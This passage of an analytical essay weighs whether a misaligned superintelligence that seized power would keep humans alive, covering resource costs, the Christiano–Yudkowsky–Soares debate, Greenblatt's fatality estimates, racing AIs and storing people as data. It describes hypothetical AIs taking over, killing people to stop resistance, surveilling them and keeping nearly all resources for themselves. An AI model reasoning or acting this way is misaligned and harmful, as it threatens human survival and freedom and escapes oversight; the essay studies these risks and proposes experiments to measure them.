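| Every galaxy it can reach | one part in five billion, or about one galaxy | less than half a billionth of one star |

An AI that wanted to expand through the universe would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth its sunlight. Nearly all of its loss from sparing Earth would come from any delay to its departure, and even the longest delay calculated above, 4.4 years, would reduce everything it could ever have by only a little under a billionth.

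In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered what humanity would lose from such delays. He argued that every year without space colonies loses an enormous number of possible lives, but that a utilitarian should care much more about ensuring that colonisation eventually happens. He estimated that cutting the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

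A superintelligence with cosmic ambitions could reason the same way. By Ord's figure, it should accept a five-year delay to improve its chance of success by one in a billion. It could therefore be very patient, but it might not be safe for people. If leaving them free raised its risk of failure by one in a billion, perhaps because they might build a rival AI, that would be as bad for it as a five-year delay. It could reduce the risk by watching people closely, which would take few resources but leave them little freedom.

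### Slight kindness

Since providing for people would take so little of a superintelligence's resources, the dispute has narrowed to whether it would care about them even slightly. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) describes an exchange on this between Soares, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback. It calls the exchange "unresolved".

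Christiano's evidence is that people, the only highly intelligent minds we can examine, care a little about creatures with no power over them. A trillionth of the world's output is about $120 a year. If we instead take the same fraction of output as the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, the figure is about $54,000 a year, and humanity spends far more than that on protecting wild animals. Christiano also expects a trained AI to have a messy mixture of preferences. The more preferences it has, the better the chance that at least a trillionth of their total weight favours the people it deals with. He doubts that training would remove such a slight preference, because acting on it would use almost none of the AI's resources.

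Yudkowsky replies in the 2023 interview that making an AI care a tiny amount is as hard as making it care completely. He compares it to a computer that usually runs the old operating system DOS but occasionally runs Windows 11, since somebody would still have to write all of Windows 11. The comparison works if developers have to put concern for people into an AI deliberately and in full. It is less persuasive if training leaves an AI with many partial preferences that nobody designed, as Yudkowsky expects.

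Soares has a better reply. He grants that people might have an enjoyable future if an AI used a trillionth of its resources to give them exactly what they want, but he thinks few of the many ways to care about weaker creatures would suit us. An AI could ruin people by granting their careless wishes, or remake them into something it liked more. Needing only a trillionth of its resources would not protect people if the AI could use that trillionth for something similar that it preferred. Soares says he might spend $5 to satisfy the wishes of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures capable of friendship.

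People can harm what they care about. Dog lovers, for example, have bred some dogs that can hardly breathe. Christiano's argument makes it plausible that a superintelligence would care about something connected with people, which casts doubt on confident predictions of extinction. It gives much less reason to expect that people would like the result.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimates what it would take for misaligned AIs to keep people alive after seizing effectively all power in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he describes as low-effort and very speculative. He expects that keeping people alive would delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, and thinks the delay would very likely be under a year. He estimates that it would use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach.

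He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70% chance that the AIs would have such a motive and that it would be enough. After allowing for the possibility that the AIs care much more than slightly, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills everyone at 15%.

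AIs might also kill many people to take over or to stop them from fighting back. A slight motive to keep people alive would not prevent this, because the AIs would have much to gain. Counting all causes, Greenblatt guesses that about half of all people would die on average, and that the chance of human extinction would be about 25%.

One reader accepted his reasoning but not his numbers, and gave no more than a 10–15% chance that the AIs would care about people at all. The reader thought that if developers were skilled enough to give an AI real concern for people, it probably wouldn't have taken over. Both sets of numbers are guesses. The gap between 85% and 15% comes almost entirely from different expectations about how training shapes motives, and better estimates of the resources needed to provide for people would not narrow it.

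### Impatience, rivalry and neglect

Greenblatt lists three conditions in which a slightly kind AI would still let people die. Christiano also names the first two as dangers.

An AI might be too impatient to wait. If it valued each year 5% less than the year before, as many investors do, it would lose about 0.4% of everything it wanted by waiting a month. An AI that gave people only a trillionth of its concern would never accept that loss. Its discount rate would have to be below about 0.0012% a year for a month's delay to lose it less than a millionth. Greenblatt notes that impatience would also make an AI less likely to seize power, since a takeover takes time, and more willing to accept a deal with people.

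Several AIs might race one another. Suppose two equal AIs both double their industry every eight months, and one waits a month to protect people. It would then have 92% as much industry as its rival, and its share of the total would fall from 50% to about 48%. If both doubled every 16 days, its share would fall to about 21%. A delay that would barely matter to a lone AI could therefore decide which of two rivals won. If they could make and enforce an agreement to both wait, neither would lose ground.

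An AI might also never get around to providing for humans. People and companies neglect many things that they would mildly like to do and that would take few resources, because each needs some attention to arrange. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion would probably be better at getting such things done, but he doesn't rule out neglect.

### Trade and caution

A superintelligence that cared nothing for people might still keep them in case it one day met aliens, or AIs built by aliens, that valued humanity and would give something in return. Greenblatt lists this among the reasons it might have a slight motive to keep people. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay compares it to storing an inherited work of art for a dollar a year in case a collector turns up. If the chance of finding a buyer were one in a million, keeping the Earth sunlit for people would be worthwhile as long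 as the buyer would give more than 0.05% of the Sun's output in return.

But an AI storing people for a buyer could store them as data, which would take far fewer resources. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that 100 terabytes could describe the connections in a human brain, and that a diamond made of two kinds of carbon atom could hold 5 × 10^22 bits per gram. At that density, records of all eight billion people would fit in about 130 grams. Yudkowsky has mentioned the possibility that an AI would store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later. Such an AI could scan everyone and dismantle the Earth while it waited for a buyer, though most people would not call that being spared.

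Another reader suggests that an AI might spare its makers to show other AIs that it can be trusted. An AI known to have destroyed the people who built it might find it harder to make agreements. Others answer that powerful AIs might regard people much as we regard rocks, and so would learn nothing about an AI's trustworthiness from how it treated people. They might even take its generosity as a sign that they could exploit it.

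Arguments from caution are also weak because an AI could imagine a being that would reward almost anything. If it spares humanity because some being might reward that, it has a similar reason to preserve every beetle species, or to harm people in case a different being would reward that. These arguments make extinction somewhat less certain, but they give no reason to expect that the AI would keep people comfortable.

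### Survival and abundance

Keeping people alive takes fewer resources than keeping the Earth as it is. Greenblatt points out that a slightly kind AI might boil the oceans and move people into shelters. It might use even less by scanning their brains and running them as computer programs, which he thinks could take around a trillionth of its resources or less. He counts this as survival only if the people agreed to it, or would agree after thinking it over.

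Giving everyone a wealthy person's standard of living would take 72 terawatts, which is 90 times the energy in everyone's food but less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. An AI that wanted people to live well could therefore provide this almost as easily as it could feed them.

The AI's motive matters much more. The reader who disputed Greenblatt's numbers describes an AI that loses one point for each person it kills, gains ten points for each star it gives to people and gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself. This AI would accept a short delay to avoid killing eight billion people. It would then keep every star for itself and give people what they needed to stay alive. An AI that disliked killing might provide shelters indefinitely without ever considering whether the people in them wanted anything better.

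People could also die before abundance arrived. An AI that spent on people a millionth of whatever power it had at the time, and saved nothing for them in advance, could not feed everyone until it controlled almost five times as much power as Earth receives from the sun. It could not give everyone American levels of energy until it controlled more than 400 times as much as Earth receives. If it started with the world's present 20 TW and doubled its power every eight months, it would reach the second level in about 14 years. A more patient AI could provide for people from the beginning and accept slightly slower growth.

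The energy needed to provide for people would not stay small if the population kept growing. At 1% growth a year, the population doubles about every 70 years. After 42 doublings, or roughly 3,000 years, people using as much energy each as Americans do today would need the Sun's entire output. An AI that cared only slightly about people would limit their numbers long before then. People might have everything they wanted except control over their future, and commenters on Yudkowsky's essay disagree about whether living as an AI's pets would be acceptable.

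### What would settle the question

Researchers could measure how much of their own success current models give up for somebody else's welfare. They could give an agent a long and demanding task in which one route slightly harms a bystander, then make avoiding the harm reduce the agent's success more and more until it stops avoiding it. To test for neglect, they could add dozens of small favours that take almost no effort and count how many the agent does when it is busy. Changing the bystander from a person to an animal or another program would show whose welfare affects the agent's choices.

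Researchers could measure an agent's impatience in a similar way, by offering it less computing power now or more later and seeing how much it gave up to avoid waiting. They could also have several agents compete and see whether they kept an agreement to protect bystanders when breaking it would bring an advantage. As with other tests of motive, the results would be more convincing if researchers could also find the preference inside the model and use it to predict the model's choices.

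The engineering question is easier to answer. Somebody could extend Armstrong and Sandberg's model to include the Earth, run it with and without protection for the planet at several doubling rates, and report the difference in time. If protecting the Earth delayed the AI by months, as seems likely, a patient AI with any concern for people would accept the delay. If the delay were decades, even Greenblatt's figure of a billionth would be too low. Neither result would show whether an AI had that concern, so the experiments on motive are more useful for predicting what would happen to people.
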